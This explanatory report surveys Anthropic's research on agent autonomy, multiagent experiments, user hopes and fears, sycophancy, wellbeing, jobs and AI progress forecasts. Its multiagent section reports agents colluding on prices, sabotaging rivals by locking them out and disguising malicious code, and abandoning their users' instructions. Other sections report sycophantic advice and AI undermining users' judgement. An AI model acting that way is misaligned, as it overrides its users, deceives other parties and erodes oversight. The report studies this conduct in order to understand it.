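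Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, partly because METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledged, because METR's figure is how long a person would need, while Anthropic's is how long Claude works. Claude might finish a five-hour human task in 20 minutes. Better evidence is that, between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

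The researchers examined nearly a million individual actions, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that other companies build on Claude. Almost half were in software engineering. Claude judged that 73% had a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. People were less often involved in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic can't see what happens outside these actions, so a person may check an agent's work later without appearing in the data. Some of the riskiest actions were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place.

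These were early findings about a fast-changing product. A later study by Anthropic's economists found that by spring 2026, Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### How agents behave together

Anthropic can learn little from usage data about how agents treat one another, because outside Claude Code it can't link separate actions into a longer sequence. The Frontier Red Team studied these interactions through experiments instead and reported the results in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026).

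In one experiment, three to eight agents ran competing shops, each with orders to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to communicate, they still matched one another's public prices to the penny. Such matching matters for competition law, which often depends on proof that rivals made an agreement.

Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one run, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game gave their separate versions of the code the same name. That did little harm, but when agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, they sent it 2.4 million requests and got 117 accepted. A group of people would probably not all have had the same bad idea at once.

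The researchers also told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed they were being sabotaged and retaliated by locking rivals out of their accounts and disguising malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out.

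Even when agents settle a conflict peacefully, the result can be a problem for their users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

Newer models were also better at noticing when another agent was lying to them. But most models did badly when the evidence for a decision was split among a group of four agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents found the right answer about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts nearly always succeeded.

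All these agents were Claude models, often with identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents from different companies to vary more. The experiments show what can go wrong but not how often it happens outside the laboratory.

### What 81,000 users hoped for and feared

Conversation records rarely show why people use AI, so the team also asked them. Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results as *What 81,000 people want from AI* on 18 March 2026, a week after the Institute's launch.

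Claude asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-up questions to the answers. It asked, for example, what people would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. It then sorted the interviews into categories, and a small team of researchers analysed them with names and other identifying details removed.

The largest group, 19%, wanted help doing better work. Others wanted personal growth or better health (14%), help managing daily life (14%) or more free time (11%). Many began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked why they wanted it, they talked about their families. A worker in Colombia valued finishing early because it left time to cook with their mother. Altogether, 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted.

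The most common worry was AI's unreliability (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and loss of human control over decisions (22%). Anthropic also paired five benefits with related harms and checked whether people had experienced each one or only expected it.

| Benefit | Mentioned | Seen first-hand | Related harm | Mentioned | Seen first-hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 33% | 30% | Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% |
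| Better decisions | 22% | 19% | Unreliable answers | 37% | 29% |
| Emotional support | 16% | 13% | Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% |
| Saving time | 50% | 37% | Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% |
| Economic gains | 28% | 19% | Loss of work or income | 18% | 4% |

People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Teachers and academics were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to have seen thinking skills decline, presumably in their students. Tradespeople reported large learning benefits and almost no such decline. Anthropic suggests that AI helps most when people choose to learn, and that students on compulsory courses are more likely to use it as a shortcut. Teachers may also be better placed to notice the decline.

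The interview sample is large but not representative, and recruiting more people in the same way wouldn't fix that. Everyone interviewed already used Claude and had volunteered to discuss AI with an AI. People who had given up on Claude, or who refused to use AI at all, were unlikely to take part. Nearly half of those interviewed came from North America or Western Europe.

Anthropic made this mistake when it first published the study. It wrote that 67% of people worldwide viewed AI positively, and a day later corrected this to 67% of interviewees. In a separate Anthropic survey, only 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The two figures measure different things, but they are a reason not to treat Claude's users as representative of the public.

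The order of the questions may also have influenced the answers. Claude asked about people's hopes first, then about developments that would go against them, which encourages people to name a benefit and its matching harm. Anthropic replied that the link between benefit and harm varied a lot from pair to pair, which the order alone would not explain.

### Personal advice and Claude's values

Anthropic said in the May agenda that it wanted to study the "values" that AI systems express by measuring how far Claude's written constitution influences its behaviour after release. Conversations about advice are useful for studying this because Claude often has to choose between pleasing people and being frank with them.

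Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April and found that about 6% were requests for personal advice. Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or praise, in 9% of these. For example, it might tell someone that their partner was clearly in the wrong after hearing only one side. The rate was 25% for advice on relationships and 38% for spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

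Anthropic used these patterns to write imaginary relationship problems for training Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It then tested both models on real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Hitzig's job is meant to create the same kind of link between social research and training in economics.

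Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things had changed between the models. Claude also graded the answers, so it could miss faults it shared with the model it was grading. Anthropic can measure how closely Claude follows the company's idea of good advice, but that doesn't show whether the idea is right. For example, some users may want sympathy when Anthropic thinks they need frankness.

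### Emotional dependence and wellbeing

When it launched, the Institute planned to study people's emotional dependence on AI. Clark told Field that social media had affected society by changing the people who used it, and that he wanted to know whether AI was doing the same.

Anthropic had already looked for signs of this in a 2025 study of 4.5 million conversations. It classed 2.9% of them as emotional or personal, according to AI World's *When Users Mistake AI for Therapists* (2025). Users often sounded more positive as these conversations went on. But Miles McCain, one of the researchers, told Axios that the team could not claim any lasting emotional benefit (*How Claude became an emotional support bot*, 2025).

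Emotional use looks much more common when researchers count people instead of conversations. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet reported significant social or emotional interactions with AI. Someone who confides in Claude once a week and uses it for work every day adds little to the share of emotional conversations but counts fully in a survey. The survey also covered other chatbots and defined these interactions broadly.

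People can also be pleased with a conversation that harms them, so satisfaction ratings are a poor guide to whether AI is good for people. *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026), a study by Anthropic's Alignment team, which is outside the Institute, searched 1.5 million conversations for cases where Claude might have undermined a person's own judgement. Such cases were rare, but the people affected at first rated the conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.

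The Institute's most direct study of these effects is Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published on 2 December. The company had promised such a study in March. It surveyed 2,192 Claude users that month and 624 of them again six months later, Huxiu reported. The researchers measured life satisfaction, relationships, how competent people felt and how well they understood their own minds.

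How much people used Claude had no clear connection with their wellbeing. People who used AI deliberately, and felt in control of their use, scored better on all four measures. The strongest correlation, 0.36, was between this kind of use and how well people understood their own minds. But this doesn't show that deliberate use improves wellbeing. People who feel in control of their lives may also feel in control of their AI use, and the answers about AI use and wellbeing come from the same questionnaire.

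Over the six months, only participants' sense of competence changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. Among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times the average. A quarter of that age group said in interviews that AI had weakened one of their skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. The skills they mentioned most were writing code by hand and thinking independently, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026).

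Yet 80% of the people interviewed about skills said they had improved one or learned a new one. The two results are compatible because 69% of the new skills involved relying on AI. Someone who learns to build an app with Claude has gained a skill but may not feel more competent without Claude.

The study can't establish whether AI caused the decline, because it had no comparison group of people who don't use AI, and more than two-thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey. 凤凰网 argued that AI was not to blame, because people who used Claude more over the six months felt slightly more competent. But that doesn't rule AI out. A programmer could hand over only the hardest part of the job and lose confidence in their ability to do it, without using Claude any more than before. Other people may feel less capable because they have seen what AI can do.

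The results on dependence are mixed. In March, 69% of respondents said they could easily go a day without AI, but more than a third sometimes used it out of habit rather than need. Relationships did not change significantly over the six months, although 7% said they now turned to AI instead of asking someone for help. Serious harm to a few people can be missed in an average, and the people AI has hurt most may be the least likely to answer a second survey.

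An experiment could answer some of these questions. Anthropic could randomly assign some volunteers a version of Claude that asks them to try a problem before it helps, then test everyone's unaided skills six months later. Because the assignment would be random, a clear difference between the groups would be good evidence that how Claude helps people affects what they can do without it.

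## What has it found about jobs and the economy?

Anthropic's economists have not found that AI has raised unemployment, but they see the first possible effect of AI on hiring among young people. This is almost the same age group whose sense of competence fell most in the wellbeing study, people aged 18 to 24. The Economic Research team draws on records of Claude use, surveys, a study of Anthropic's staff and a model of the US economy up to 2030.

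### From a conversation to a statistic

To produce the Economic Index, the team has Claude read a sample of conversations and match each one to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The team can then link the task to an occupation and its typical wage. Claude also labels what the conversation produced and whether it was for work, study or personal life. Anthropic publishes results for every US state and hundreds of occupations.

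The index separates automation, in which Claude does a task with little input, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user only gives an order ("translate this document") or gives one and then asks for changes.

Suppose an office manager asks Claude to edit an email to a supplier, then to make the tone more casual. Claude labels the conversation as work, the output as an email draft and the pattern as automation. It matches the request to a correspondence task, which probably belongs to the occupation of secretary. The conversation is then counted among the 7% of work conversations that produce an email draft. The record doesn't show that the user is a manager, or whether she would otherwise have asked a secretary to write the email.

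Such mismatches are common. Managers made up 23% of the Claude users who answered a survey for the June edition, but only 4% of sessions matched a management task. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for things other than managing.

About 93% of conversations in the June edition produced an output that Claude could classify, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Tasks from better-paid occupations used more computing power, and users were also more involved in them, with about one and a half times as many turns. Anthropic takes this as a sign that, in the most valuable work, Claude assists people more than it replaces them.

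How much people delegate depends heavily on which product they use. The median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has only one human prompt.

The Institute promised in May to publish the index's data more often. Earlier editions each covered one week of conversations. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, but its public data page lists the last update as 26 June.

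### Which jobs are exposed to AI?

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) used the index to measure "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Observed exposure is far below what the technology could do. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks in computing and mathematics, but people were using Claude for only 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption potential*.

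The economists then checked whether workers in exposed occupations had fared worse since ChatGPT's release. They found no systematic rise in unemployment. People aged 22 to 25 seemed to be starting jobs in those occupations about 14% less often, relative to unexposed ones, but the result was barely statistically significant. Some may have stayed in their old jobs or chosen other careers, and surveys that track job changes contain errors. Three days after publishing the paper, Anthropic corrected a graph in which the labels of the two groups were swapped, TechInformed reported.

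Exposure also doesn't mean that Claude does the task well. In its January report, Anthropic adjusted the measure for how often Claude succeeds, and found that success falls as tasks get longer. By the adjusted measure, Claude could still do large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects.

The survey behind the June edition covered about 9,700 regular Claude users and linked their answers to their usage. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. Respondents worried more about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%. People who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more, though the pattern held when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude. The respondents were an unusual group, as about 30% worked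 in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

### How work changed inside Anthropic

Usage data can't show what an employer does once its staff have AI agents, so the team studied its own employer, Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues published the results in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* on 16 October 2026. Dominguez explains in *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026) that they used personnel records, logs of agent activity, calendars, Slack messages and hiring managers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees.

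Juniors at Anthropic had fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff since early 2025, according to passages quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). Anthropic tripled in size and was hiring more technical staff than before, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. If a company hires 27 juniors a year while its total technical hires rise from 100 to 300, the junior share of hires falls from 27% to 9%.

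There is better evidence that AI reduced demand. Anthropic's adverts for junior posts fell especially sharply after December 2025. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that in an internal survey in April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hiring managers now value judgement and the ability to work independently more, and technical knowledge less. Clark gave the same explanation in his interview with Reason, saying that "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*.

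By August, employees' agents were running for six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. These ratios are a poor measure of how much agents achieve, because one person can run many at once and an agent can spend hours on something useless. Output, including code per engineer, rose as employees adopted agents. But employees did not adopt them at random, and the keenest may have done so first.

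The agents' main constraint is human attention. They spend about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to respond. Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists the results for a week's output:

| Department | Hours to read a week of agent output |
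|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

Engineers' agents produce more than six million words for them each week. Engineers don't need to read most of this, but they have to decide which parts to check. Employees have responded with "meta-work", such as writing instructions for groups of agents or setting one agent to review another, and it grew from 10% to 22% of their work. Agents make it harder to decide what needs attention because they are bad at judging urgency. One engineer compared them to children, one of whom wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger. Hochstein, a software engineer, noted that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

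### Why Anthropic is a poor guide to other employers

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. It is ahead of most companies in using AI, but it also differs from them because its staff build Claude and try new versions early, and many of them write software, which is among the things Claude does best. In an earlier study of its engineers, Anthropic acknowledged that it was describing a "privileged position".

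A famous company whose shares are rising can also attract experienced people whom an ordinary employer could not, so it might have favoured them even without AI. It can rely on other companies to have trained them, which can't work if the whole industry does it. Hochstein points out that if software companies stop hiring juniors, there will eventually be no senior engineers to hire.

When Anthropic published the study, the Guardian expected the company to list on the stock market as soon as November. Researchers quoted by the newspaper questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). A finding that agents work more hours than staff is good advertising for a company that sells agents. But the findings about junior hiring and idle agents are less flattering, and Anthropic would probably have left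 them out of a pure sales document.

The team has since looked at other employers. *Working with AI*, which Anthropic published on 23 November 2026, draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees reported few layoffs but reduced hiring, as at Anthropic. The companies often got the most value when they reorganised jobs around AI instead of adding it to existing ones. All 58 are Anthropic's customers, so the interviews can't show what is happening at companies that tried AI and gave up, or never tried it.

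### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that turns assumptions about AI into figures for growth, wages and unemployment. The paper attaches no probabilities to the results. The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. In a nurse's job, for example, AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions, and it might record vital signs by itself. The nurse may also gain a new task, such as checking how well an AI system prioritises incoming patients.

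Each scenario combines five assumptions about AI:

- how many tasks it can affect
- how widely people use it for them
- how much more productive it makes each task
- how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one
- how many new tasks for people it creates

In the model, each task goes to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The model also includes assumptions about how hard it is to change occupation and how slowly wages adjust.

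AI can make some tasks cheap without making the whole economy cheap, because people still need the other tasks. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with an elasticity of substitution, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5. At that value, a task's share of total spending changes with the square root of its relative cost. If AI cuts the cost of reviewing contracts to a quarter and other prices barely change, contract review's share of spending halves. Spending shifts to tasks that AI has not made cheaper, and these increasingly limit growth. The choice of 0.5 matters because published estimates range from below one to above one, and above one, spending would shift towards the cheaper task instead.

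The table compares the three scenarios, based on the report and its online companion, Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. "Knowledge workers" here means people in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | 4% of all tasks | could do half of knowledge work, but people do most of it without AI | does almost half of today's knowledge work |
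| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual growth | less than half a point faster | about twice the normal rate | 15% |
| Knowledge workers' wages | little affected | roughly flat | 11.5% lower than without AI |
| Other workers' wages | little affected | higher | 34% higher than without AI |
| Unemployment | up 0.1 points | within the historical range | nearly one in five knowledge workers |
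| Workers' share of income (now 60%) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The 4% figure comes from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

The last row matters most for who gains. GDP is $34.1 trillion in the modest scenario and $44.4 trillion in the extreme one, but workers as a group earn about $20 trillion in both, so the extra $10 trillion or so goes to the owners of capital. Electricians and nurses would do well, while many programmers and call centre staff would be looking for work. Growth that fast could also bring in a lot of extra tax revenue, and in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Clark advised policymakers to "get ready to spend".

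Economists who read a draft, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, made several criticisms that Anthropic says remain open. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated what the data already showed. The model leaves out recessions and any government response. It also leaves out capable robots, which could lower the wages of the manual workers who gain most in the model, and the possibility that unemployed people spend less and so cause others to lose their jobs.

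The model gives research a surprisingly small role for an institute that worries about self-improving AI. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require recursive self-improvement, but the model doesn't show how that would happen. In the model, AI-assisted research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030, because physical tasks such as experiments slow researchers down. Korinek and colleagues say this figure is probably too low, and more than one reviewer agreed.

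It isn't yet possible to tell from current data which scenario is under way, since they mostly diverge after 2027. A quiet labour market in 2026 fits both the modest scenario and the early stages of the extreme one. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show the model's inputs, which are how quickly AI improves and how quickly it spreads, so there may be some warning before the effects on jobs appear.

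Anthropic also asked 10,980 American adults for their own assumptions and ran them through the model. The median answers came close to the substantial scenario, and about a tenth of respondents had expectations in line with the extreme one. These expectations don't make either outcome more likely.

### Retraining, and agents that trade for people

How badly a wave of automation hurts workers depends partly on whether they can learn another occupation. David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Massenkoff review the evidence on retraining programmes in a paper published by Anthropic. The model behind the scenarios assumes that a displaced software engineer who finds work as an electrician immediately earns the same wage as everyone else in manual work. In reality, the engineer would need training and would probably start near the bottom of the pay scale, so the model may understate what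 displaced workers lose.

The team has also studied how AI might change markets. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each person's agent then haggled with the other agents to find them a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could check how well each agent modeled their tastes.

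The agents ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their owners did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their owners' tastes.

The researchers then repeated every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. How well an agent negotiated depended more on its model than on its instructions. If this also holds for wages or rents, people who can afford a better model may get better deals, and telling a weaker agent to bargain harder won't make up the difference. But the result may not apply there, because a free book is a low-stakes prize and colleagues have little reason to cheat one another.

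Project Swap followed Project Deal, a less controlled experiment with real money in which agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in a week, according to NDTV. Anthropic ran four markets side by side. Two used only its stronger Opus model, and two mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku.

### Does outside evidence agree?

In its economic policy framework, Anthropic cites *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, as evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits Massenkoff and McCrory's tentative finding about young workers, although that finding concerns how often people start new jobs rather than how many have jobs. The two are related, because fewer starts would in time leave fewer people employed. Korinek and colleagues note that the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations is mixed.

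A fall in junior hiring can have causes other than AI, since employers who are cautious about the economy often cut junior posts first. If young people's hiring fell just as much in jobs with little exposure to AI, something else would have to explain at least part of the decline. Some managers at Anthropic said they hired fewer people because of AI, which is more direct evidence of a cause, but Anthropic is a very unusual company.

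Usage data can mislead about whether AI assists people or replaces them. Collaborative conversations made up 53% of those on Claude.ai in February 2026, up from 52% in November 2025, PPC Land reported. But coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, through which companies build Claude into their own software, according to The Decoder. In 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through the API was automated, compared with about half on Claude.ai. If people move their most automated work elsewhere, the remaining conversations look more collaborative even when nobody has changed how they work.

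Counting sessions also doesn't show where AI is most valuable. In a study of 207,049 research sessions, data analysis accounted for about a third, but scientists surveyed for the study ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*. Claude's records don't show when a company doesn't hire a graduate, either. To detect that, economists need payroll data and job adverts from both employers that use AI and employers that don't.

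Anthropic's leaders describe AI's effect on jobs very differently. In July, when unemployment was 4.2%, McCrory wrote that the team did not "see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" (Fortune, 2026). A month earlier, Dario Amodei had argued that AI might inherently cause lasting job losses. Both could be right, because Amodei was talking about the future. In May 2025 he had said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a period that ends in 2030.

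## Has AI progress borne out the prediction made at the launch?

When Anthropic launched the Institute, it predicted how fast AI would improve. Nine months later, AI is improving about as fast as the company expected on tasks with answers that software can check. Progress on work that requires judgement looks slower and is harder to measure. How soon AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs depends on how fast it improves.

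### What Anthropic and Clark predicted

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that "far more dramatic progress will follow in the next two years" than in the five years since its founding. The two-year period ends in March 2028. Anthropic's reason was that improvements in AI are "compounding over time". Improvements can compound because a better model can help researchers build the next one sooner.

Anthropic didn't say how it would measure progress or how much would be enough, so almost any impressive new model could count as a success. It therefore helps to decide in advance what would count against the prediction. If the best models from several companies barely improved on hard new tests for a year, that would be strong evidence against it. A return to the slower pace of the early 2020s would be weaker evidence.

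In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Favaro and Clark described how progress could stall. More computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, or chips and electricity might run short. They thought a stall unlikely because every ability they could measure was still rising along the same kind of curve. METR had seen no slowdown either. But the early part of a curve that later flattens looks just like exponential growth, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so the data so far can't show where a plateau would be.

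Clark's own forecasts are more precise. He told Field at the launch that he expected powerful AI by the end of 2026 or early 2027. In May, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. He meant a system that, when told to "make a better version of yourself", would do so without further help. Even a dated forecast is hard to refute when it is a probability, since if no such system exists in January 2029, Clark could fairly reply that he had given that outcome a chance of almost 40%.

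### How time horizons work

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success on a task of t hours can be written as 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the horizon and b sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks.

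"Half the time" is an average over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Favaro and Clark compared three Claude models. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take people about 90 minutes, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had found that the length of tasks AI models could do doubled about every seven months from 2019, but Favaro and Clark estimated that it had recently doubled about every four months.

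If the horizon starts at 12 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches 768 hours by March 2028, or about 19 working weeks of 40 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches only about 129 hours, or just over three weeks.

Growth to 768 hours would be "far more dramatic" progress if measured in hours, but not if measured as a multiple. The horizon would grow by 756 hours, compared with less than 12 in the previous two years. But with a steady four-month doubling time, it would grow 64-fold, less than the 180-fold increase between March 2024 and March 2026. Anthropic also said that AI development is accelerating, which would mean that the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

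### How far to trust the trend

Whether the three Claude figures show progress slowing depends heavily on the middle one, for Sonnet 3.7. With the current figure, the horizon grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Kwa and colleagues originally put Sonnet 3.7's horizon at around 50 minutes, before METR enlarged its set of tasks. With that estimate, the horizon grew about 12-fold and then 14-fold.

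Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the first year's growth was in this easy range, so the second year's eightfold increase may represent as much progress as the first year's, or more.

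The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain because METR had few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Six doublings would turn 5.3 hours into about eight working weeks and 66 hours into about two working years.

The pace of growth in time horizons is more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. Plausible errors could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This helps in judging Anthropic's prediction, which is about pace. ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

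### What has happened since March

By May 2026, METR's tests could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. METR also warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, and it could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

In November METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which gives results from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer than the earlier ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

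GPT-6 Astra was available by October, seven months after the launch. Starting from 12 hours, doubling every four months gives about 40 hours by then, and doubling every seven months gives 24. A working week is about 40 hours, so Astra's result fits the faster trend. The match is less exact than it looks, because METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks instead of timing them. Still, tasks taking days did come within reach in 2026, as Favaro and Clark had said in June they could.

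This was faster than some well-informed people expected. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

AI has advanced even more visibly in mathematics. By October it had solved hundreds of important open problems, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). It also seems to have solved one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems in September, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a problem of that kind by December 2027 at 7%. In March 2026, models were helping mathematicians with research, but few people expected them to solve such problems within the year.

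Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than a month after the Institute's launch. By Anthropic's count, the model found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in its first weeks. It was also the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. Such cybersecurity abilities are also spreading. In October the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

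Several companies have contributed to this progress, so a problem at one lab would be unlikely to stop it. On an index of general ability compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 in October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart also report that within six months the best models went from struggling with Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy game, to winning over 90% of games at the basic level.

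### Where AI has improved less

Software can quickly check whether an attempt at a task in mathematics, programming or hacking worked. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Epoch AI found that progress had clearly accelerated on several measures of ability since 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

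METR tested this by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then graded. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their evaluation designs have improved somewhat. METR rated Opus 5.5's "borderline above the bar" and those of models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But METR has too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend.

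Results on research judgement are mixed too. A model may be able to carry out a week-long experiment without being able to tell whether it is worth doing. In their June report, Favaro and Clark took 129 moments at which Anthropic's researchers had gone off course while working with Claude, and asked models what to do next. A separate Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better about 20% of the time.

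Ordinary office work combines many of these difficulties. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average. An article that meets two-thirds of the requirements is usually not fit to publish, so this score doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that the newest models didn't meet Epoch's standard for employees either.

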